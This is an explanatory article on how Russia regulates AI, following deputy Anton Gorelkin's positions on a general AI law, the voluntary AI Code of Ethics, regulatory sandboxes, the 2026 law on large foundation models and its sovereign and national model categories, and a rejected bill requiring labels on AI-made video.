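# Anton Gorelkin on how Russia should regulate AI: one general law or separate rules

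## Who Gorelkin is, and the rules Russia had before its AI law

Anton Gorelkin, born in 1982, is a member of the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, for the governing party, United Russia. He began as a journalist in Kemerovo, a coal-mining region of Siberia, where he reported for the news agency TASS. In 2011 he moved to the regional administration, where he became a deputy governor, and in 2016 he entered the Duma on his party's list. He has held a Kemerovo constituency since 2021 and kept it in September 2026 with 69.16% of the vote, according to VSE42.RU's *Кто прошёл в Госдуму от Кузбасса на выборах* (2026). Most of his legislative work concerns the internet. In 2019 he proposed and later withdrew a cap on foreign ownership of important Russian websites, and in December 2024 he introduced a bill on video games. Since 2023 he has also chaired the board of ROCIT, an old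 public organisation concerned with the Russian internet.

Gorelkin is first deputy chairman of the Duma committee on information policy, information technology and communications. The new Duma reappointed him on 13 October 2026, according to the business daily Ведомости (*Горелкин переназначен первым зампредом комитета Госдумы по информполитике*, 2026). Each bill in the Duma goes to one lead committee, which advises the chamber on whether to pass it at first reading. The committee then collects amendments and sorts them into those it supports and those it opposes, and deputies usually vote on each list as a block at second reading. A lead committee can therefore change most of a bill's content between the two readings, though it cannot pass a bill by itself.

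A new committee has probably taken over that role for AI. On 24 September 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the head of United Russia, announced a separate committee on digital development and artificial intelligence, according to Meduza's *В Госдуме появится комитет по ИИ* (2026). Six days later the Duma approved Alexander Sidyakin as its chairman. РИА Новости's *Сидякин возглавил комитет по ИИ* (2026) reports that the committee will handle the regulation of AI, digital platforms, online marketplaces and unmanned systems, and that the previous Duma had no committee of that name. Gorelkin stayed on his existing committee, which is now more likely to give an opinion on a general AI bill than to steer it.

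Gorelkin is easy to confuse with Anton Tkachev of the party New People, who held the same title on the same committee in the previous Duma and often comments on AI. Tkachev joined Sidyakin's committee on 17 November, according to Парламентская газета's *Депутат Ткачев вошел в состав Комитета Госдумы по цифровому развитию* (2026).

### One refused loan under three kinds of rule

In his remarks on AI, Gorelkin repeatedly addresses whether Russia needs one general law or separate rules for separate uses. For example, if a woman applies for a loan in her bank's app and a scoring model rejects her application within seconds, what can she do about it?

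A framework law is a general statute that sets definitions, principles and powers and leaves the detail to later laws and government decrees. It must establish what counts as an AI system and who is responsible for one. The Digital Development Ministry tried to do this in a draft it published on 18 March 2026 and later rewrote. According to the law-firm guide *Закон об ИИ в России*, the draft covered the full cycle of developing, introducing and using AI. A summary by another law firm, KKMP, lists the four roles the draft created, each with its own duties: the developer of a model, the operator of a system, the owner of a service and the user. A bank that uses someone else's model through a programming interface, or builds its own filters and prompts on top of one, would be an operator. If it also gives outside users access to the service, it would be the service owner too.

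Under a law of this type, the refused applicant would look up a list of the duties that operators and service owners have toward her. The main attraction is that the same list would apply if a clinic or an employer had turned her down. The drawback is that one list has to suit a lender, a hospital and a maker of chatbots. Either the duties stay vague, or the government fills them in later by decree, which moves much of the real decision outside parliament.

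Sectoral regulation means separate rules for particular uses of AI, usually written into existing laws. Under banking rules alone, nobody has to decide whether a lender's scoring model counts as AI. Russia's 2013 consumer credit law allows a lender to refuse a loan without giving reasons, unless another federal law requires them. This applies whether a loan officer or a neural network makes the decision. Under the law on credit histories, the lender must report the refusal and the ground for it to a credit bureau, and the applicant can ask for her file. Parliament could give her further rights, such as a review by a human, by amending the credit law. The central bank, which already supervises lenders, would enforce the change, but the amendment would not cover AI used in medicine or hiring.

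Russia already regulates some uses of AI across sectors through a rule that doesn't mention AI. Article 16 of the 2006 personal data law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal consequences for a person. An organisation needs the person's written consent or a federal law that permits the decision, and the person may object to the result. Whether a refused loan has "legal consequences" is debatable, and a bank can ask for consent in the application form.

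The remaining option is soft regulation, which consists of voluntary codes, standards and recommendations that carry no legal penalty. The applicant's bank can choose whether to sign a code that promises to treat her fairly. If it signs and then breaks the promise, the code gives her no claim in court.

A country can use all of these together, and some Russian politicians describe them as stages. Alexander Babakov, a deputy speaker of the Duma, said in June 2026 that lawmakers would settle basic terms and general principles before writing rules for individual sectors, according to Ferra.ru's *В Госдуме обозначили этапы будущего регулирования ИИ в России* (2026). Nothing links Gorelkin to this plan, but it suggests that much of the Russian dispute is about whether to pass the general statute first or to learn from practice in separate fields what it needs to contain.

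### How the AI Code of Ethics works

Russia's main soft regulation of AI is the AI Code of Ethics, which companies first signed in October 2021. The AI Alliance, an association of large Russian technology companies, publishes it. According to the Alliance's page on the *AI Ethics Code*, the code is non-binding, joining is voluntary, and it covers only civilian AI. Those who may join include developers, data suppliers, customers who commission AI systems and operators who run them.

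The original English text, *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021), limits the Code to matters that Russian legislation and technical regulation do not already cover. Each new statute on AI therefore narrows the Code's scope.

The later brochure *AI Ethics Code* (2023) arranges the code's principles into groups. The first concerns people's rights and includes respect for human autonomy and free will, compliance with the law, non-discrimination, and an assessment of risks and humanitarian impact. A second concerns responsibility and includes a risk-based approach, precaution and the avoidance of harm. The non-discrimination rule is the relevant one for the refused applicant, but it is narrower than its title suggests. The 2021 text refers to intentional discrimination, while a scoring model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. The 2021 text also encourages signatories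 to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system in matters that affect their rights.

In a lecture in September 2026, Dmitry Chernyshenko, a deputy prime minister, quoted another of the Code's rules, that a human should stay responsible for decisions based on an AI's recommendations, according to RT на русском's *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026). In the loan case, this means the bank cannot blame the model. A statute would have to specify which person at the bank is answerable, and to whom.

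The Code is weakly enforced. Each signatory names an officer for AI ethics, and a commission on the Code can discuss problems and collect examples of good and bad practice. A company that breaks the Code risks its reputation and awkward questions from other signatories, but no regulator can fine it for the breach itself. Companies therefore risk little by signing, and a signature is weak evidence of how a company lends money.

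The choice between general and sectoral rules also arises in soft regulation. In November 2025 a draft annex to the Code appeared for education. The *Проект кодекса этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта в образовании* (2025) starts from the premise that the long-term effects of AI on teaching are hard to assess, and calls for a procedure by which qualified people judge whether a system is useful, effective and ethically acceptable. The Bank of Russia had already recommended its own code to banks and other financial firms in July 2025. Even voluntary general principles seem to need a sectoral supplement before anyone can apply them.

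### How an experimental legal regime works

The other tool Russia had before its AI law, the experimental legal regime, does have legal force. It is a regulatory sandbox, which lets a technology be tested for a limited time while specified legal requirements are waived or changed. Federal Law No. 258-FZ of July 2020 created the general procedure for these regimes.

A company or public body that wants to test something writes a proposal to the Ministry of Economic Development. The proposal has to name the requirement that prevents the test and say what should replace it, where and for how long. The ministry collects opinions from the agencies responsible for the requirement and from business associations. If the proposal passes this review, the government issues a decree with a programme that lists the changed rules, the territory, the conditions for taking part and the safeguards. The 2020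 law normally limited tests to three years. During the test, the agency responsible for the field monitors it and the participants report on it. Since 2024, participants must also insure themselves against liability for harm. At the end, the ministry assesses the results, and the government can propose writing the exception into ordinary law or let it lapse.

The decree can set aside a statutory requirement only if parliament has allowed it. In 2021 parliament had to amend a series of federal laws so that experimental programmes could depart from them. All other statutory requirements still apply inside the sandbox.

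Delivery robots are an example of this procedure. Ordinary traffic rules address drivers and pedestrians, and a delivery robot is neither. At the end of July 2026 officials presented a draft regime for these robots in 35 regions, with a speed limit of 25 kilometres an hour, a ban on entering narrow pavements and a procedure for accidents, according to Эксперт's *В России предложили ПДД для роботов-доставщиков в 35 регионах*. Eight weeks later, Правительство России's *Постановление Правительства России от 26.09.2026 № 1247* (2026) established a regime for transport and logistics services that use "rovers", with a programme attached. The draft allows a company to put robots on the pavement if it accepts limits that no general law contained.

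Other regimes are narrower or expand after they start. In June 2026 the government allowed driverless machines to do mining work for three years at particular deposits, including Ozernoye in Buryatia, according to ПРАЙМ's *В России установили экспериментальный режим для беспилотных машин* (2026). A regime for highly automated trams started elsewhere and has since spread to the Nizhny Novgorod and Sverdlovsk regions, according to ГАРАНТ.РУ's *Эксперимент по использованию высокоавтоматизированных трамваев расширили*. All of these regimes cover machines that move, whose accidents are visible and must be reported. It is much harder for a supervisor to notice when a scoring model wrongly rejects one applicant in fifty.

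Lawyers disagree about what the regimes are for. The usual argument for them is that a company can test a product without waiting for parliament. Solomatin's *Экспериментальные правовые режимы как инструмент противодействия дегуманизации технологий* (2025) instead treats them as a way to prevent abuses and protect basic human rights while new technology spreads. Both readings fit the robot case, but the second depends on supervisors who look closely and are willing to end a test. Incentives mostly work against such supervision, since a company that has paid for a fleet of robots will want the exception to become permanent.

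On 10 June 2026 the Duma passed a law that makes experimental legal regimes easier to introduce, according to ПРАЙМ's *Госдума упростила внедрение экспериментальных режимов в цифровой сфере* (2026). Three senators, Andrei Yatskin, Andrei Klishas and Artyom Sheikin, wrote the law, according to Совет Федерации's *Одобрен закон, совершенствующий механизмы применения экспериментальных правовых режимов и расширение их возможностей*. In July the economic committee of the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, reviewed the government's annual report on the regimes, as noted in Парламентская газета's *Комитет Совфеда рассмотрел доклад о реализации экспериментальных правовых режимов* (2026).

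Gorelkin has made no known statement on the Code of Ethics, soft regulation as such or experimental regimes. The closest is his remark at a Moscow media event in July 2026 that nobody can make the digital environment completely safe, so users' digital literacy and educational projects deserve particular attention. Российская газета's *Искусственный интеллект перестал быть экспериментом* (2026), which reports the remark, opens with the conclusion that AI needs new standards and not bans, but that is the newspaper's summary of the whole panel, not a statement by Gorelkin.

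### The argument before 2026

The Russian government set out its early approach to regulating AI in a policy paper of August 2020. It favoured rules that would encourage AI and warned against regulating too much, but the paper applied only until 2024. As that period was ending, the question of a general law came up in Gorelkin's committee.

On 11 April 2024 Alexander Khinshtein, who then chaired the committee, told journalists that AI needed a separate law, but one that should not hamper its development. He expected deputies to discuss the bill as part of their work on a Digital Code, a planned codification of Russia's information law. Interfax's *AI law necessary in Russia* (2024) reports that he also welcomed the ethical declarations that businesses had accepted but argued that they could not replace legislation. He complained that AI appeared in only two Russian laws, and only "in the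 form of referencing norms", meaning provisions that mention a subject and refer the reader elsewhere for the substance.

The count is a fair point about the laws' vocabulary but a weaker one about protection, because the article on automated decisions in the personal data law does not need the words "artificial intelligence" to apply to a scoring model. Khinshtein's argument was stronger where no older rule fits. Without a common definition, each ministry has to define AI for itself, and a company whose model serves a bank, a clinic and a school may face three different definitions. He described something close to a framework law. When he left the Duma in December 2024 to run the Kursk region, the proposal lost its most senior advocate on the committee.

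In February 2025 the government took the opposite position and declined to start with regulation, at a time when officials worried about falling behind the United States and China. The refused applicant was still covered by credit law, data law and whatever her bank had signed.

Two months later lawyers and journalists were discussing a draft that went well beyond Khinshtein's outline. Like the European Union's AI Act of 2024, it took a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the harm a system could do. The draft sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. It would have banned systems with unacceptable risk, required registration and certification for high-risk ones, and set lighter duties for the rest.

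Risk levels are meant to answer the main complaint against a general law, that it treats a chatbot and a surgical robot alike, but someone still has to decide which uses belong at which level. The European act lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from fraud detection, so a bank there can tell how its systems are classified. A Russian bank would have needed an equally definite list, and drawing one up would have meant going through banking, medicine and transport one by one, as sectoral regulation would have required anyway. The general law adds a common scale and a single set of procedures. The two camps disagreed about whether that was worth a new registration system for companies still trying to build their first competitive models.

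The April draft did not become law, and Russia ended 2025 without a general AI law. Its current general law, whose main provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, mainly supports developers and sets rules for large foundation models, according to Российская газета's *Закон для нейросети* (2026). No statement by Gorelkin from 2023 to 2025 for or against a general AI law has turned up, but he also publishes on his Telegram and Max channels, so the lack of one in press reports is weak evidence that he had no opinion.

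## The 2026 AI law and the fear of falling behind the US and China

Soloviova (2026), in *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation*, lists the duties that the Digital Development Ministry's March 2026 draft would have placed on almost every organisation that works with AI. A shop that sold goods through AI with no human involved would have had to tell its customers. An organisation whose system made decisions about people's rights on its own would have had to notify those people, who could have insisted on a human in cases the government would define.

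The strictest rules applied to state information systems and to "critical information infrastructure", which in Russian law includes important computer systems in banking, health care, energy and transport. Operators of these systems could have used only models from a state register of "trusted" models. They would also have had to appoint someone responsible for safe operation, log incidents and disconnect a system at once if it threatened to cause harm.

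### Objections from business and from civil lawyers

The ministry took comments until 15 April, and more than 150 experts responded, including representatives of the oil company Rosneft, the mobile operator MegaFon and the main business associations. According to Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs and restrict access*, they predicted higher costs, slower launches and a shift of development to other countries. They also warned that Russians could lose access to advanced tools for diagnosis and treatment. Companies facing new obligations nearly always make such predictions, so the predictions are weak evidence by themselves.

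The draft's "sovereign" and "national" model categories both required developers to carry out every stage of development and training in Russia, on Russian data. Rosneft called this technically unworkable because open sources contain too little Russian-language data and nobody has yet built the necessary computing infrastructure. The Chamber of Commerce and Industry and two other associations said that no model operating in Russia met all the criteria, since every Russian developer relies on foreign components and open datasets. If they were right, any use that the government reserved for sovereign models would have had no lawful supplier. Another association, APKIT, couldn't tell the two categories apart because their core requirements were identical.

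The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, a body of senior lawyers that reviews bills affecting the Civil Code, objected on different grounds. According to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the council thought parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright. The draft would have protected a sufficiently original work whether a human or an automated system had made it, but the Civil Code defines an author as the citizen whose creative labour produced the work. The draft also allowed developers to train models on protected works without permission. The lawyer Alexander Zhuravlev told the business daily Коммерсантъ in May that such training is hard to describe as quotation, one of the free uses copyright law already permits.

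### The June rewrite and two days in the Duma

By June the ministry had cut the bill to 13 articles. A government commission approved the new version on 22 June, as Парламентская газета reported, and the government sent it to the Duma three days later. The Duma passed it at first reading on 7 July and at second and third readings the next day. The Federation Council approved it on 17 July, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026), and the official legal portal published the signed law on 26 July. Its main provisions took effect on 1 September. The table compares the law with the March draft, based on accounts by Soloviova, Denuo and Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

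| | March 2026 draft | 2026 AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI systems in general, from development to use | Large foundation models only |
| Who has duties | Developers, operators, service owners and users | Mainly developers of sovereign and national models; providers of large models and owners of big platforms have a few duties toward users |
| Sensitive systems | Only "trusted" models from a state register | Only sovereign or national models, in cases that the government names |
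| Cross-border AI services | A ban | No ban |
| Liability for harm | Detailed rules for each participant | A general clause without detail |
| Copyright in AI-made works | Protection if the work is original | No rule on protection; providers must tell users who owns the results |
| Start | Planned for 1 September 2027 | 1 September 2026, with many provisions following on 1 March 2027 |

Business FM's *Наталья Касперская высказалась о «спешно принятом» законе об ИИ* (2026) reports that Natalya Kasperskaya, the president of the security company InfoWatch, complained that the law had gone from submission to adoption in a week, which she called unprecedented for the IT industry. She also said the law ignores the opinions of experts. The bill spent 13 days in the Duma, but her complaint about haste is fair because the lead committee had one day to deal with amendments between the first and second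 readings.

Alexander Yushchenko, another first deputy chairman of Gorelkin's committee, had expected a slower process. In June he promised round tables with industry and said the rules should be reasonable and not prohibitive, according to the radio station Говорит Москва. Gorelkin is not known to have commented on the bill between March and July 2026, so it is unclear whether he wanted a general law, a narrower one or none. The Duma's report, *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), quotes only its speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, who described the new law as a framework and said the Duma must return to its main provisions before the end of the year.

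The law is general only within a narrow field. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) lists five conditions, all of which a program must meet to count as a large foundation model. It must perform intellectual tasks at or above a human level, learn from data, serve as a basis for other software, handle many different tasks and have at least 1 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

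Almost any modern chatbot meets the size threshold, since even GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. The requirement that a system perform many different tasks excludes far more systems. A conventional scoring model performs only one, so a bank that uses it to refuse a loan has no new duties under this law. The March draft would at least have given the applicant the right to know that a machine had made the decision.

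### What a sovereign or national model is

Under the law, the developer of a sovereign or national model must be a Russian company in which the Russian state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen without a second nationality controls more than half of the votes. The developer must process users' requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia. The model must also pass a check that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", under a procedure that the government has to write.

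Sovereign and national models differ in how much foreign work they may contain. The developer of a sovereign model must control its development at every stage and be able to reproduce the whole process, including the training run and the initial coefficients. A national model may include foreign components under an open-source licence, even another company's finished model. For example, a Moscow company could download Qwen, a Chinese open model, train it further on Russian texts, run it in a Russian data centre and apply for national status. The company itself would still have to determine the resulting model's essential characteristics, and the government decides which characteristics are essential.

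This answers much of the business criticism from April, since it defines the two categories differently and allows for Russian developers' use of foreign work. An IT industry source told the business outlet RBC in June that Sberbank's model qualifies as sovereign and Yandex's as national, according to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026). Two months earlier, the business associations had said that no Russian model met the criteria for sovereignty. The criteria had since changed, and the source is anonymous, so the first applications will be a better test of which models qualify.

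The law gives developers several reasons to seek either status:

- **State support.** The government can offer money, property, guarantees and information.
- **Data.** Developers get access to data from certain state information systems for training.
- **Copyright.** They may train on publicly available works without the owner's consent, if no technical barrier protects the works.
- **Reserved customers.** The government can name cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed.

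In return, the developer must secure the model, write operating rules and keep technical documentation. Other developers of large models don't have these duties, but they don't get the copyright exemption either. According to a news item on the technology forum LINUX.ORG.RU, they will have to train on openly licensed data or sign contracts with rights holders. This could hurt a small Russian company more than a new duty would. Sberbank can train freely on public texts, while a start-up that cannot meet the ownership or data-centre rules has to pay for them.

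The reserved cases matter most to foreign suppliers. Thotahewage and Tarasenko note that the law doesn't prohibit foreign models and that its explanatory note mainly mentions state information systems, but the government's eventual list could be longer. Systems that are already using a large model on 1 March 2027 can keep it until 1 September 2032 if they process and store data in Russia. According to the news agency Москва, Anton Tkachev, then Gorelkin's colleague on the committee, expected sovereign models to serve closed parts of the economy and the security agencies, and national models to be open to all citizens. The law doesn't make this division.

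### Gorelkin's criteria for national models

Gorelkin spoke about the new categories at the Eastern Economic Forum in Vladivostok on 2 September, a day after the law took effect. Парламентская газета, citing TASS, reports that he made three demands. A national model should fit Russia's "cultural code" and shared outlook, including its memes and humour. Officials should judge conformity with traditional values by a single transparent procedure. Intellectual honesty should be one of the main criteria in testing, by which he means answering honestly and unambiguously on any topic, without falling back on rehearsed wording or primitive restrictions.

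The demand for a single procedure responds to a weakness in the law. A presidential decree of November 2022 lists the traditional values, which include patriotism, high moral ideals, a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material. During the spring consultation, the Association of European Businesses objected that such concepts are not legal categories and cannot be used to decide whether a model may enter the market. The final law kept them and tied them to a status that brings developers money and customers. If each agency interpreted the values differently, a developer could pass one check and fail the next. A procedure with published questions and a published pass mark would make the outcome more predictable, though it would not make the values more precise.

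The cultural criterion goes beyond the statute, which requires compliance with law and values but does not mention humour. It makes sense as a measure of quality, because a model trained mostly on English text often misses Russian jokes and allusions. But it would be hard to apply as a condition for official status, because examiners would have to agree on what is funny. It would also mean more work for a developer that built its national model on Qwen than for one that trained on Russian text from the start. Gorelkin's reported remarks don't make clear whether a model should be disqualified for misunderstanding a meme.

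His demand for honesty is the hardest to reconcile with the law. Suppose an examiner asks a model about the war in Ukraine. Russian law punishes "discrediting" the armed forces and spreading what the authorities regard as false information about them. To pass the check safely, a developer can block the question or supply a prepared answer, but Gorelkin says a model should do neither. A frank answer might satisfy him but fail the test of compliance with legislation. The conflict disappears if an honest answer means one that agrees with the official position, but then the honesty test adds nothing to the values test.

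A fully transparent honesty test would also encourage rehearsed answers, because examiners need reference answers to score against, and developers who know them can train the model to reproduce them. Examiners could publish the method and scoring rules but keep the questions secret, as many exams do.

Gorelkin's positions do not show a clear preference for light or heavy regulation. He accepts the values check but argues about how to run it. A single procedure would reduce uncertainty for developers, and removing the primitive restrictions he opposes would loosen the filters on their models, but the cultural criterion would add a requirement.

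### Would strict rules make Russia fall further behind?

The usual argument against strict AI rules in Russia is that they would widen the country's already large gap with the United States and China. Russia produces roughly 2% of the world's output at market exchange rates, so its developers have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of audits and paperwork. Their American and Chinese rivals, the argument goes, also work under fewer limits. No statement by Gorelkin making this argument has turned up.

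Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister who oversaw the bill, shares this fear but sees it as a reason to pass a law. He told the state news service Вести on 8 July that countries, not companies, now compete over whose technology and models are better. He argued that Russia needs legal definitions and criteria to identify its own developers so that it can support them.

His argument works for part of the law, because a ministry can't give grants or data to "domestic developers" until someone defines them. But it doesn't explain the values check, since a company's ownership and the location of its servers are enough to show that it is Russian. Grigorenko also told Вести on 7 July that the bill contained no restrictions or bans. That is nearly true for developers who don't seek a special status, but less true for a public agency that the government may later forbid to use a foreign model.

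The point about market size is sound but incomplete. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, but a small market can also be protected. Under the 2026 law, a company that passes the checks gets customers whom foreign rivals cannot serve, which could be worth more to Sberbank or Yandex than the documentation costs. Smaller developers would lose out, as would customers who have to buy a weaker or more expensive model.

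The claim that rivals face fewer limits is wrong about China. Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required providers to uphold "core socialist values". Services that can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. A company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public is exempt. Chinese developers have still produced the open models that Russian companies now build on, which shows that a country can check models for values and still compete. The rules may still be expensive to follow, and a company with a huge home market can absorb costs that would bankrupt a Russian one.

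The United States fits the argument better, because it has no general AI statute. Developers there still face copyright suits, consumer protection law and state legislation. In September 2025, for instance, California passed a law requiring the developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Some regulation is now normal. The Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026) cites an OECD count of more than 80 legal acts on AI.

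The argument also depends on rules being an important cause of Russia's lag, which is its weakest part. Russia fell behind before it had an AI law. Western export controls have cut it off from the official supply of advanced processors since 2022. Experts whom Российская газета cited in June said limited access to chips is one reason even China trails the United States. Capital is also expensive. The central bank's key rate reached 21% in October 2024, which makes it hard to finance a data centre that will take years to pay for itself. Rosneft's complaint about missing data and computing infrastructure is further evidence that the lag has other causes. Lighter rules would not supply chips, capital, data or infrastructure, though heavy ones could waste part of what Russian developers have.

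Gorelkin's remarks about the AI race concern how it hurts consumers. On 25 September he wrote on his channel in the messenger Max that the drawbacks of AI were becoming noticeable even to convinced techno-optimists. He mentioned a possible threat to the intellect of new generations, but wrote mostly about memory chips. According to Парламентская газета, he argued that companies in the global race plan so many data centres that demand for memory has reached a record, so prices are rising and manufacturers are giving up cheap smartphones. He expects people in developing countries to suffer most, and other devices to become more expensive and worse.

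Data centres and phones do compete for memory chips from the same few manufacturers. Gorelkin's forecast that cheap smartphones will disappear is less certain, because memory prices have historically moved in cycles and high prices encourage new factories. Russian regulation could do little to lower memory prices, since the demand comes overwhelmingly from American and Chinese companies. He drew no conclusion about Russian law from these costs.

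### The implementing rules

Since September the dispute has shifted from the law itself to the decrees. Grigorenko told Вести on 24 September that a second package of measures was not under discussion. The government was drafting criteria for sovereign and national models and rules on access to data, and he expected practice under the framework law to develop gradually over several years. Volodin promised to return to the law within months, which suggests a faster schedule, although the Duma could review the main provisions without adding to them.

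In October the ministry announced that it was preparing six decrees, according to Российская газета. At the same time a group of experts published a separate draft law on the safe use of AI systems. It would add requirements for manufacturers and operators, protections for users and rules on responsibility for errors, restoring much of what the June rewrite removed.

Critics had expected the decrees to cause trouble. In July an expert named Batulin, quoted by LINUX.ORG.RU, said the many secondary rules that could follow the framework law were a greater danger than the law itself, because small companies lack the resources to comply with them all. In September РБК reported that the law was not yet restricting developers but that experts saw possible barriers ahead. On 27 November an expert told Business FM that the ministry's newly drafted rules could slow the development of Russian models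 by creating many bureaucratic obstacles for companies.

That is one person's forecast about rules that have barely begun to operate, but the law makes it plausible. The June rewrite removed most of the March draft's duties, and the law lets the government decide by decree how a model earns its status, what the values check involves and where foreign models may not be used. A long application procedure could burden a developer as much as the duties that business opposed in April. Gorelkin's single transparent procedure would have to be set by one of these decrees, and the ministry can adopt or ignore his criteria without another vote in the Duma.

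## Labelling AI-made content

Gorelkin has openly opposed one narrow AI rule, a proposed requirement for online platforms to label videos made with AI. Three deputies from outside United Russia, Dmitry Gusev, Alexei Zhuravlev and Mikhail Delyagin, introduced the bill in November 2025. He spoke against it in April 2026, when his committee recommended rejecting it, and again in June, when the Duma voted it down. He also attacked a labelling clause in the March 2026 draft.

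### What the rejected bill required

The bill would have amended Russia's 2006 law on information. According to KKMP, it covered "synthetic" video, meaning video that AI had wholly or partly created, changed or processed so that it imitates real objects, people, events or actions. It did not cover text, still images or sound. The definition clearly included deepfakes, which show real people doing or saying things they never did. KKMP found it unclear whether the definition also included genuine footage after someone had used an AI tool to reduce noise or correct colour.

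The duty fell on the owners of "information resources", not on the people who made the videos. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Law on Information, Information Technologies, and the Protection of Information* describes these owners as social networks, video-hosting platforms and other online information systems. They had to apply two labels. Viewers would see a notice such as "generated by AI" throughout the video. The file would also carry a machine-readable tag recording the use of AI, the date of the tag and the platform's owner. The tag had to survive copying and downloading, and be impossible to remove without special tools.

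A companion bill proposed fines of 10,000 to 50,000 roubles for citizens, 100,000 to 200,000 for officials and 200,000 to 500,000 for companies. The top fine was worth about $7,000 in June 2026, which is little for a large social network. The Duma returned the bill in late November 2025 because it lacked the government's official opinion. Unless its sponsors resubmitted it, deputies voted in June on a labelling duty with no fine.

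Compliance would have cost far more than the fine. A platform would have needed software to detect AI video, new procedures for uploading and converting files, and a review of its archive, since old unlabelled videos could also have broken the law.

### Gorelkin's case against labels

In a March interview with TASS, reported by www1.ru, Gorelkin criticised that month's draft, which would have made labels on AI-made content mandatory on online platforms. He said that neural networks already create more than half of the content on social platforms, and argued that labelling every such post will become meaningless if the share grows to 90%. Social networks would also have to spend heavily on automated checks, which he called irrational. He therefore wanted to label what people make without AI, as shops label farm produce, and said he would ask colleagues to change the approach before they created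 a rule they would later have to cancel.

In April he said the deputies' bill would mean having to "label 90% of the entire internet" while scammers labelled nothing, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Duma Committee Rejects Bill Mandating AI-Generated Content Labeling Online* (2026), which cites Interfax. He doubted that mandatory labels would do much against illegal uses of AI.

Neither report gives a source for Gorelkin's figures. The 90% forecast predates the Russian debate. In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, repeated an estimate that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. It is unknown whether Gorelkin took his number from there. He used it differently in the two statements, first as a forecast about social media and then as a measure of the whole internet. His colleague Marina Kim told TASS in August that AI's share of online content had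 recently risen from 20% to 70%, according to Lenta.ru, again with no source. All such numbers depend on what counts as AI-made, and the share is much larger if photo filters count than if only fully generated material does.

Even if the 90% figure were accurate, it would have little relevance to the rejected bill, which covered only realistic video. The bill's unclear wording on edited footage gives Gorelkin's position some support, but parliament could have fixed the wording with an amendment excluding routine editing.

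Gorelkin's claim that a very common label loses its meaning is also only partly right. If every label were correct, a viewer would learn the same thing whether the labels marked the 90% that AI made or the 10% that people made. The two schemes differ in cost, in how people react and in what happens when labels are missing or false. People do tend to stop noticing a warning that appears on nearly everything, so he has a point about visible labels. But a browser or a fact-checker's software could read the machine-readable tag however common it was.

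### Would fraudsters defeat a labelling rule?

The case for the bill was reasonable. Gusev told the Duma that 70% of citizens can't distinguish an AI-made video from a real one and that such videos mislead Russians every day, according to the advertising trade site Sostav. He argued that compulsory labels would make checking easy, because a missing label would itself be a violation. An inspector would then need to prove only that AI made the video, not that the person who posted it meant to deceive anyone. *Международный опыт распознавания и маркировки ИИ-контента* (2026), a review for a Russian interagency group on deepfakes, reports that the number of deepfakes rose from 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025, though its sources include companies that sell fraud detection.

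Gusev's claim that labelling needs no additional spending is wrong if platforms have to find the videos themselves. He also said in his speech that the person who posts an unlabelled AI video is responsible for it, but under the bill, as KKMP summarises it, the platform is responsible.

A labelling duty on users fails in the way Gorelkin described, since a scammer is unlikely to label his own AI-made content. It may even help him. In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, readers judged the unmarked false headlines to be more accurate. If honest users label their AI videos, a scammer's unlabelled video could likewise look more genuine.

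A rule that requires platforms to find and label AI-made videos doesn't depend on fraudsters' cooperation. But it works only as well as detection software, which misses some AI videos and flags some real ones. It also doesn't cover cloned voices on the telephone or fake videos in private chats, which fraudsters often prefer to public pages.

The duty could instead fall on whoever provides the AI model. The service would mark each file as it generates it, including files made by fraudsters. Platforms could then check for the mark instead of guessing. This also answers the complaint about volume, because a service can mark a billion files automatically. But a fraudster could still download an open model, run it on his own computer and alter it so that it leaves no mark. He could also try to strip the mark from a finished file.

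Gorelkin's objection is therefore strong against a duty on users, weaker against one on platforms and weakest against one on model providers. Since September 2025, China has required AI services to mark what they generate and platforms to check uploaded files for the marks. This shows that a large country can put such a system into operation, though not that labels reduce fraud. Labels also have a purpose unrelated to crime, since most misleading AI videos probably come from people who want attention and who might comply if a platform could limit their reach.

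### Who would check a "made by a human" label?

Gorelkin's alternative of labelling human work has advantages. If the labels were trustworthy, people could treat everything else as possibly artificial, and a fraudster would gain nothing by leaving his video unlabelled. The burden would fall on authors who want the label, and platforms would not have to examine every upload.

But a fraudster could add the label. A label that raises the value of a video gives people a reason to use it falsely, so someone has to check. Food labels work because somebody can inspect the farm. Under Russia's law on organic products, in force since 2020, a producer may use the organic label only after certification. Nobody can inspect an essay this way, because a writer can retype a chatbot's text and the result will contain no trace of the machine.

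Photographs and video are easier. Some cameras can cryptographically sign a file when they record it, and editing software can then log each change. Yuri Markin, a researcher at the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, listed confirming authenticity among the purposes of labelling in a presentation on digital watermarks in May 2026. A watermark, a signal hidden in the file, can also identify the owner, or differ in each copy so that investigators can trace how the file spread. These methods can show where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it, but not that its maker worked without AI, because a camera that signs its files can film AI-made content on a screen.

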